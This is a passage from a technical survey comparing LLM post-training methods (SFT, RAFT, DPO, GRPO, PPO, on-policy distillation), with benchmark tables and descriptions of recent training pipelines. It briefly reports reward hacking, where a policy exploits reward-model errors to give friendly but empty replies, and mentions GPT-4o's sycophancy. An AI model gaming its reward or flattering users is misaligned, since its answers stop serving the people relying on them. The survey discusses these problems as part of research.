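Researchers usually group these methods by their loss, as supervised, preference-based or reinforcement learning, which puts RAFT with instruction tuning and RRHF with DPO. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues instead sort first by who generated the training text. This groups instruction tuning, LIMA and ordinary DPO together as off-policy methods. Online DPO moves closer to RLHF, even though its loss is the same as ordinary DPO's. By the same rule, RRHF with a fixed list of answers is off-policy. RAFT fits best with what the survey calls self-improvement loops, which are closer to RLHF than to instruction tuning.

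The survey uses this grouping because outside text can introduce behavior the model almost never shows, while training on the model's own text mostly shifts probability among behaviors it already shows. Suppose a fifth answer is excellent, but the model gives it only once in 100,000 attempts. A single demonstration immediately gives that answer a weight of 1, while PPO would need about 100,000 samples on average to produce it once.

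But the source of the training data doesn't by itself determine what a method can do. DPO is off-policy, yet Zhao and colleagues expect it mainly to shift probability among behaviors the model already has, because the model could usually have produced both answers in a pair. They present their categories as tendencies, not fixed labels.

The text can also come from two different models when an AI agent works over many turns. The agent sees a history of earlier actions before it chooses the next one, and one model can supply the history while another supplies the next action. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) give the source of the history and the source of the action separate terms in their version of the common formula. In SFT, a teacher supplies both the history and the action to copy, while in reinforcement learning the model being trained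 supplies both.

Their own method mixes the two. The student and a stronger teacher take turns at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. At every turn, the student learns to copy what the teacher would do, with a weight of 1 as in SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software issues, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks. Both scored at least 3.6 percentage points higher than students trained with SFT, GRPO or another teacher-based method.

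The comparison with SFT is especially useful because the weights and the teacher are the same. Much of the gain probably comes from training on situations the student gets into. But the SFT data included only attempts that passed the tests, so who wrote the history is not the only difference between the two datasets.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one step, but most methods change their weights as training goes on. Suppose each method takes a step of size 1 using the first table's weights and then sees the same four answers again. Leaving out KL penalties, and assuming that PPO's value model keeps up, the next weights are:

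| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, LIMA and RAFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 0.74 | −0.26 | −1.26 | −2.26 |
| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| DPO on A over D, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| RRHF, ten-token answers | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

PPO now lowers B's probability because B's reward, still 1, is below the average of 1.26. DPO's weights shrink as the model learns the pair. RRHF raises B's probability more strongly than before because the first step left B as the least likely answer. GRPO's weights stay the same only because the group of answers is unchanged. Fresh samples would include the better answers more often, which would raise the group's average.

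Clipping drops out of *DeepSeekMath*'s analysis because the paper assumes only one update per batch of samples, as in its own training run. Many developers make several updates per batch, and the clipping rule can then matter a great deal. Lv and colleagues report that the developers of two newer algorithms, DAPO and CISPO, criticized PPO for discarding tokens that help keep a model's answers varied. Another algorithm, GSPO, clips a much larger share of tokens than PPO-style methods but trains more efficiently. CISPO and GSPO use the same advantages as GRPO, so a table of advantages alone would not distinguish the three.

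The formula also doesn't cover how a developer finds good answers to weight, or how a network will respond to the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair being a model before and after further training. It estimated how strongly the models' internal connections contributed to their answers on math problems. On the MATH benchmark, average strength rose in every setting for the three pairs that used PPO or GRPO. For the one DPO pair, it rose in some settings and fell in others, by about 4% at most. One pair is too few to say that DPO generally works this way, especially since the pairs also differed in their starting models and data.

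Finally, every method uses its judge's verdicts as if they were correct. *DeepSeekMath* notes this about the methods it covers, and adds that even PRM800K, a carefully labeled set of steps from math solutions, has errors in about 20% of its labels. If a reward model mistakenly gives a bad answer a 3, as it did with answer E earlier, PPO with a baseline of 0 gives that answer a weight of 3, more than it gives A. In SFT, a mistaken demonstration likewise gets the full weight of 1.

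## Imitation, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning on the same task

In the running example, RAFT and PPO take nearly the same first step, although only PPO gives bad answers a negative weight. Researchers study whether those negative weights help real models by changing only the training signal and keeping the model, prompts and tests fixed. Most use problems with checkable answers, so errors in a reward model can't distort the comparison.

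### Seven methods on the same math problems

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues trained two models on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems ranging from high school exercises to olympiad questions. In each round, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. A program scored each solution 1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The table shows average accuracy on three math benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

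| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Reinforce is an old algorithm that uses the reward as the weight, without a value model or a group average. In this comparison, RAFT kept every correct solution instead of one per prompt, and never trained on a wrong answer. It achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. Iterative DPO did train on wrong answers but came last. It ran on different code from the other methods, which may explain part of the gap.

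RAFT makes several updates on each batch of solutions, so after the first update the solutions come from a slightly outdated policy. RAFT++ corrects for this with PPO's clipped update, using an advantage of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. It therefore stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. Using PPO's probability ratio without this limit did worse than plain RAFT.

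Yao and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, repeated the comparison on five benchmarks. RAFT++ and GRPO nearly tied on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (49.06 and 49.07), and GRPO led 38.11 to 36.42 on a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

### Why RAFT++ starts fast and then stalls

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a drop in *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. The starting model in the running example has an entropy of 1.28, and a model that always answers A has an entropy of zero. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and its progress slowed once entropy was low, probably because the model had stopped trying different solutions.

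Chance alone can cause some of this loss. Suppose a model produces each of two correct solutions to a problem half the time. If RAFT++ samples the first one, a step of size 1 raises its probability to 73%. The model is then more likely to sample it again, and nothing in the training objective restores the second solution's probability. GRPO leaves both probabilities unchanged, because all the sampled solutions are correct and so have an advantage of zero.

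The clipping limit contributes to the stall, along with the missing wrong answers. When a token's probability could rise by up to 28% instead of 20%, the Llama model's entropy stayed more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training.

### Prompts on which every answer fails

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time fails all four attempts 41% of the time. When that happens, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four solutions and raises that of others, which may be no better. GRPO gets no learning signal from the prompt, because all four rewards equal the group average.

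Xiong and colleagues tested several changes to Reinforce and found that removing prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong improved training reward the most. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped little, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds of prompt, matches GRPO. The researchers conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it ignores prompts with only wrong answers.

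One result doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer to a failed prompt a weight of zero, yet adding only that step to Reinforce did not improve the reward. So the way an algorithm weights groups with both right and wrong answers must matter too. These tests covered only the Llama model and measured reward during training, so they are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

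### What wrong answers add

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (March 2026) agreed in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* that GRPO is more complicated than it needs to be, but called negative feedback indispensable. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems using LoRA, with eight answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Their simplified method, RGRA, keeps GRPO's advantage estimates but drops the clipping. The table shows averages over five English math benchmarks.

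| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.7 | 27.7 | 14.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

Most of the evidence for negative feedback comes from the smallest model, where RAFT's answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. On the other two models, RAFT trailed GRPO by 1.3 and 1.1 points, less than in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. The gap on two Chinese math tests was larger, however, reaching 4.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The format reward may also have contributed to the collapse. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring answer even when all eight are wrong, so it can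 select a short, wrong answer for its format alone. Keeping only correct answers would have prevented this.

The two papers also seem to disagree about clipping because their training setups differ. Xiong and colleagues made several updates per batch, which is when clipping matters. RGRA samples from the current policy, so it has no outdated answers to correct for.

There is a mathematical reason to expect negative weights to make little difference when samples are fresh. Suppose A and B are correct in the running example and C and D are wrong. Averaged over samples from the starting model, one step of size 1 changes the logits as follows:

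| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 1, wrong 0 | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Correct 1, wrong −1 | +0.14 | +0.28 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The second row is twice the first, so doubling the learning rate for the first would make them equal. In general, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update. Negative weights can still change how noisy individual updates are, how much each prompt counts, and what happens once the samples are out of date. Those differences can add up over a long run, as the loss of entropy under RAFT++ shows.

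Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. One step of size 1 against D lowers its probability from 0.40 to 0.22 and raises those of all the other answers, with A going from 0.10 to 0.11. The model can still give those other answers, but this helps only if some of the likely ones are right.

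### Training on one rule and testing on another

RAFT and all the reinforcement learning methods above train on the model's own answers, while SFT usually trains on answers from another source. This difference may affect how well the training generalizes to new situations.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares further SFT with reinforcement learning using PPO. Both started from the same SFT checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and used equal compute. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, street navigation, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows the percentage of card games solved and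 of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also did better than SFT when only the images changed. After training on black cards, success on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

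The contrast is large, but the near-zero navigation scores probably overstate how much SFT damaged the model's ability to navigate. A model that has learned always to answer "north" fails when the only valid answers are "left" and "right", even if it can work out the correct route. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With up to ten checks per card problem, its score under the new rule rose by 5.99 points, but with one check it rose by only 0.48, so much of the benefit in the card game seems to depend on practice at revising.

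Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first. Without it, the base model's output was rambling and every run failed. When reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rule.

Later work attributes more of the generalization gap between SFT and reinforcement learning to the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap in vision-language models by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize as well as reinforcement learning given enough data from a suitable source. It also cites a study by Ren and colleagues in which SFT on long worked solutions improved reasoning in other fields, depending on training length, data quality and the base model's ability.

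The match between teacher and student matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both students learned from the answers of Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions from outside the training tasks, the Qwen3 student beat the models trained with reinforcement learning, while the Gemma 3 student lost abilities across a much wider range of tests. "SFT memorizes" therefore fairly describes narrow training on one rule, but not training with the supervised loss in general.

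### Forgetting, and which factor causes it

A model can also lose abilities it already had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO and SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. GRPO kept the old abilities nearly constant as the new one improved, even without a KL penalty, while SFT improved the new ability at a substantial loss to the old ones.

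GRPO differs from SFT both in using the model's own answers and in pushing down bad ones. To separate the two, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Answers from outside | SFT | SimPO |

Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO caused about as much as SFT. The source of the answers therefore determined how much the model forgot, and training on wrong answers made little difference.

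Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, report enough numbers to roughly estimate each factor's share. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested it on the other two tasks and on harder math and safety. For SFT, they used answers written by Llama 3.3 70B and kept only the correct ones. The table averages their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over the three training tasks, in percentage points.

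| Method | Gain on the trained task | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.6 | 25.4 |
| Reinforce | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | 24.7 | 0.5 |

Switching from SFT to Reinforce, which also learns only from correct answers, removes about 96% of the difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO. Switching from Reinforce to GRPO hardly changes forgetting but raises the average gain by 15 points, and GRPO gained more in all six cases. Those 15 points are an upper estimate of the benefit of learning from wrong answers, because GRPO also rescales the rewards and one arithmetic result accounts for more than half of the increase. When Xiong and colleagues tuned each method, GRPO led RAFT++ by less than a point.

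The model's own answers also have to be fairly recent. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but there was little or none when the model generated new answers before each pass through the data, much as in RAFT. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) similarly compared fresh samples with a fixed dataset, using the same SFT loss for both. Training on fresh samples shortened the model's reasoning without hurting accuracy, while the fixed dataset shortened it less and made accuracy much worse.

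Training on even a small share of a model's own text can reduce forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught models a sequence of tasks. One 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks, but only 0.65 when training included some of its own outputs, with a replay budget of 10%. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original data, so the quality of the answers matters as well as their source.

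### Why outside answers do more damage

Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far training moved a model predicted how much it forgot. They measured this distance as the KL divergence from the original model on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models.

The running example shows why on-policy training might move a model less. If A and B are both correct, keeping only correct samples from the starting model gives A a third of the time and B two thirds. This distribution has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the starting model, the lowest possible for a policy that always answers correctly. If a teacher always demonstrates A, SFT instead moves the model toward A alone, which has a divergence of 2.30.

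If this account is right, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when given suitable demonstrations. In the toy task, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when the researchers trained the model on the correct labels closest to its original predictions.

But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found cases where the relationship failed. In a small experiment from *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models moved almost exactly the same distance by another measure, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

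Some of the damage comes from particular tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to tokens in the demonstrations where the model confidently predicts something else. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.01, an SFT step raises that token's logit by 0.99 times the step size, nearly the largest change possible. The model's own samples rarely contain such tokens, and leaving them out of SFT greatly reduced the loss of general abilities. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a mathematical analysis of a simple classifier, that learning the style of even correct answers can disturb what the model learned earlier.

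### SFT with gentler settings

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the claim that SFT must cause forgetting. They repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues saw SFT cause the most forgetting, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of other abilities. On tool use with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gentler training settings sacrificed 1.03 points on the new task but preserved 9.27 points on old ones.

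Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but SFT then learned too little. Batch size may explain the difference. For a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches mean more updates, so the model can still learn the task when each update is small.

Joshi and colleagues mainly compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that also learns from demonstrations. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, given the demonstration, guides each token. SDFT also caused severe forgetting under some settings, but it tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT did.

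The 96% figure describes SFT with the settings that Chen and colleagues used, and these results show that much of that forgetting was avoidable. Training on the model's own answers still makes forgetting easier to avoid, which is useful when a developer can't test every old ability after each run. However, the new paper includes only a limited comparison with GRPO and doesn't repeat the wide search over settings in which Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning kept its advantage.

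### From checkable answers to human preferences

Checkable answers make these comparisons cleaner, but they also remove several problems that arise when training on preferences. For example, a program can detect that all four solutions to a math problem are wrong, whereas a reward model gives four bad condolence letters different scores. GRPO therefore still reinforces the best letter, and Reinforce-Rej has no clear rule for discarding the prompt.

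Rejected answers may also be more useful when quality is a matter of degree. They made a much larger difference in the SLiC-HF experiments on summaries than in the comparison of RAFT++ with GRPO on math. Direct comparisons on preference data have given mixed results. RAFT beat PPO in 2023, but their training setups were unequal, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning has consistently performed better since.

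Training on the model's own answers also protects less reliably when the reward is a learned score. A policy trained on fresh samples can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as RRHF did when it generated friendly but empty replies. InstructGPT's alignment tax also arose during on-policy reinforcement learning, despite the KL penalty.

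## How current models combine the methods

Developers usually combine several of the six approaches, though researchers often compare them as alternatives. A typical pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and adds preference training, reinforcement learning or both. Developers often reuse answers that score well at one stage as SFT data for another.

### The Llama models and DeepSeek-R1

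Meta's Llama 2 chat models, from July 2023, are an early example of combining these methods. Meta fine-tuned them on 27,540 demonstrations and collected more than a million human comparisons to train reward models. For most of the later rounds of training it used only rejection sampling, the same selection step as in RAFT. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned all the model sizes on the best ones. It added PPO only towards the end. One round made the model worse at writing rhymes because Meta had trained it only on samples from the round before. Meta then began including the best answers from all earlier rounds.

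For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with DPO after trying both and finding that DPO took less compute and produced models that followed instructions better. In each of six rounds, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, kept the one its reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on those answers, and then applied DPO to human comparisons. It also added a small SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, partly to stop DPO from making those answers less likely.

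DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, relied much more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on a few thousand worked solutions and then trained it with verifiable rewards. It sampled about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on all 800,000. It then ran reinforcement learning again, with both verifiable rewards and reward models, to produce R1. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples for SFT alone to train the model that outscored s1 on AIME.

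### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough to show what each stage contributes. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the whole training of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they released the data, the code and the model as it stood after each stage. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three stages after pretraining:

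| Stage | Data | Source of answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | Mostly two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Filters, and checks where possible |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | None for individual pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself | Programs, or an AI judge for chat |

Each DPO pair contained one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer would usually be better, so nobody compared the two. The reinforcement learning used a modified version of GRPO without a KL penalty. About a fifth of its prompts were general chat, for which an AI judge scored each answer between 0 and 1.

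The table below shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which the researchers extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest math (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
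| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO produced most of the gain in coding and all of the gain in chat. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at following precise instructions, which a program can check, but the longer run erased DPO's entire gain in chat. The later stages mattered even more for the Instruct version, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. At 32 billion parameters, its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning.

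To see whether both later stages were necessary, the researchers left each one out of the training of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The model trained with both scored highest, averaging 74.1 over ten tests, compared with 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning. On these averages, reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than directly after SFT (1.8), although Ettinger and colleagues write that it yields greater improvements after DPO.

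DPO also improved a model that further SFT made worse. When the researchers gave a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model further SFT on the chosen answers alone, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a bad one, instead raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, averages 83.2 on these tests, so even answers from a much stronger model can be poor SFT data. The researchers suspect that these answers were worse than the ones Olmo 3 had already learned from. The result is strong evidence that rejected answers can be useful, though it comes from a model already trained on 2 million demonstrations.

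The three stages together took about 9 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning was slow because the model had to generate its own answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The researchers estimate that generating them used about five times as much computing as updating the model.

### Preference training in two models of 2026

Mistral kept DPO but switched to an online version. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The instruct versions went through SFT and then online DPO, and the reasoning versions through SFT, GRPO and then online DPO. For each prompt, the current model writes two answers and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The DPO loss uses these probabilities instead of a definite winner and loser, much like the soft labels in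 DP3O. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically counts as the loser.

Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT alone or offline DPO. The reasoning models had become good at hard problems but were worse at conversation, and online DPO compensated for this. Applied after GRPO, it substantially improved the two larger models on chat benchmarks. The smallest model showed no significant gain on those benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations.

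A model can also benefit from its teacher's preference training. During SFT, the instruct versions of Ministral 3 learned to match the token probabilities of a larger Mistral model, which served as the teacher. A teacher that had undergone preference training always gave substantially better results than one that had only undergone SFT, even after the students had their own preference training.

JetBrains skipped preference training for its coding model Mellum 2. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly follows SFT. A program can check the answer to every training prompt, so the developers saw no reason to train a reward model and risk adding its errors.

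### Distillation on the student's own answers

Several other models of 2026 add *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes an answer, and at each position a stronger teacher model calculates probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by minimizing KL(π ‖ π_teacher), where π is the student. As in reinforcement learning, the student is trained on its own answers, including its mistakes. But it gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole answer.

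In the running example, suppose the teacher is the best RLHF policy at β = 1, which gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.43, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.09. The student is the starting model. The weight on each answer is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, or 1.45, 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. These weights equal DPO's implicit rewards. Adding 0.55 to each gives the true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and adding a constant doesn't change the average update. The student's first update is therefore the same on average as PPO's, although the student never receives a reward.

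Distillation and RLHF still match after the first step, because the RLHF objective equals a constant minus β times KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. Distillation from a perfectly trained RLHF teacher therefore has the same goal as RLHF. Real teachers are imperfect, and a student that copies one closely will also copy any flaws the teacher acquired from its reward model.

DeepSeek used this method to merge specialists. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trained separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO. It then trained a single student on a weighted sum of the divergences from more than ten of these teachers:

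L = Σ_i w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i)

Here π_i is a teacher and w_i its weight. This distillation replaced a stage in DeepSeek's previous pipeline that applied reinforcement learning to all areas together. Many earlier versions of on-policy distillation compare the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student wrote, which takes little compute but gives noisy updates. DeepSeek compared them for every token in the vocabulary and found training more stable.

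In *GLM-5* (2026), the last training stage uses on-policy distillation to restore skills lost in earlier stages. The Chinese developer Z.ai trained GLM-5 for one goal after another, and each stage could erode skills from the ones before it. The models saved at the end of those earlier stages served as teachers. Because the feedback comes from the difference between teacher and student, the developers needed only one answer per prompt, instead of the group of answers that GRPO uses. Zhao and colleagues call this role "behavioral consolidation", meaning that distillation preserves and transfers behavior between stages as well as compressing large models into small ones.

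*Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter Meta model that learned from Muse Spark, a much more capable Meta model. Meta trained Muse Glimmer with SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning, including RLHF. The developers report that the distillation stage consistently led to better results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning.

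| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, reinforcement learning, online DPO |
| Mellum 2 | SFT, reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | SFT, reinforcement learning in several stages, on-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and reinforcement learning for each specialist, on-policy distillation into one model |
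| Muse Glimmer | SFT, on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning |

On-policy distillation has not replaced SFT in any of these models. In DeepSeek-V4 it replaced one stage of reinforcement learning, but the teacher models still needed reinforcement learning to become good enough to distill from.

### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google name their methods but give few details. In its 2025 account of GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI wrote that it fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

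These documents omit how many examples or comparisons the companies used, how they weighted the rewards, and how much each stage improved the model. They also leave unclear whether the companies use DPO. OpenAI began offering it in December 2024 to customers who fine-tune its models, but that is little evidence of how OpenAI trains its own.

Outsiders can't easily work out the missing details from a finished model. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using about 2.6 million training items. They then tested 13 methods of detecting whether a given example had been in the training data. The best method averaged 0.558, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did somewhat better on SFT data, scoring up to 0.758 on question answering, but stayed close to chance for the other two stages.

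### Where each of the six is now

Every pipeline in the table includes instruction tuning, usually called SFT. The biggest change since InstructGPT is that other models now write many of the answers used for training.

LIMA is mainly of historical interest as a model, and developers have followed only part of its advice. They filter their data heavily, but Olmo 3's SFT dataset is more than 2,000 times the size of LIMA's. Ettinger and colleagues tested data sources one at a time, adding up to 100,000 examples from each to a small base dataset. They generally found that each source improved the score on at least one test. LIMA also recommended varied data, and these results make variety seem like a reason to collect more.

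RLHF is still used under its own name, as in Muse Glimmer, but often as one part of a larger reinforcement learning stage that also includes verifiable rewards. In DeepSeek-V4, the model being trained also evaluates its own answers against written criteria, replacing a separate reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its evaluations. DeepSeek reports that this method needs very few human annotations, but a model that evaluates its own work may miss the errors it tends to make.

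Developers now use RAFT's method under the name rejection sampling, often with samples from a different model or an earlier training run. Meta built training data for Muse Glimmer from answers that Muse Spark gave at many points in its reinforcement learning runs, keeping those with a reward above a threshold. This is closer to ReST than to RAFT's best of K. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop within one project, where the developers ran preliminary reinforcement learning and added the successful answers to the SFT data.

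Developers also still use DPO under that name, but it is optional. Zhang, Liu and Wei describe SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical sequence, yet four of the seven pipelines in the table have no DPO stage. In Olmo 3, DPO uses fixed pairs from other models to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, while in Ministral 3 Reasoning it comes after reinforcement learning and uses fresh samples.

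RRHF is mainly of historical interest. None of the pipelines above includes its loss, it trailed DPO in all four SimPO comparisons, and a 2025 survey of DPO treats it as background. Closed companies could still be using it, and SimPO and RePO still score answers by average log-probability, as RRHF did. Its way of collecting data has lasted better than its loss. The Allen Institute built preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 much as Yuan and colleagues did for Wombat, using a varied pool of models and an AI judge, and then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.
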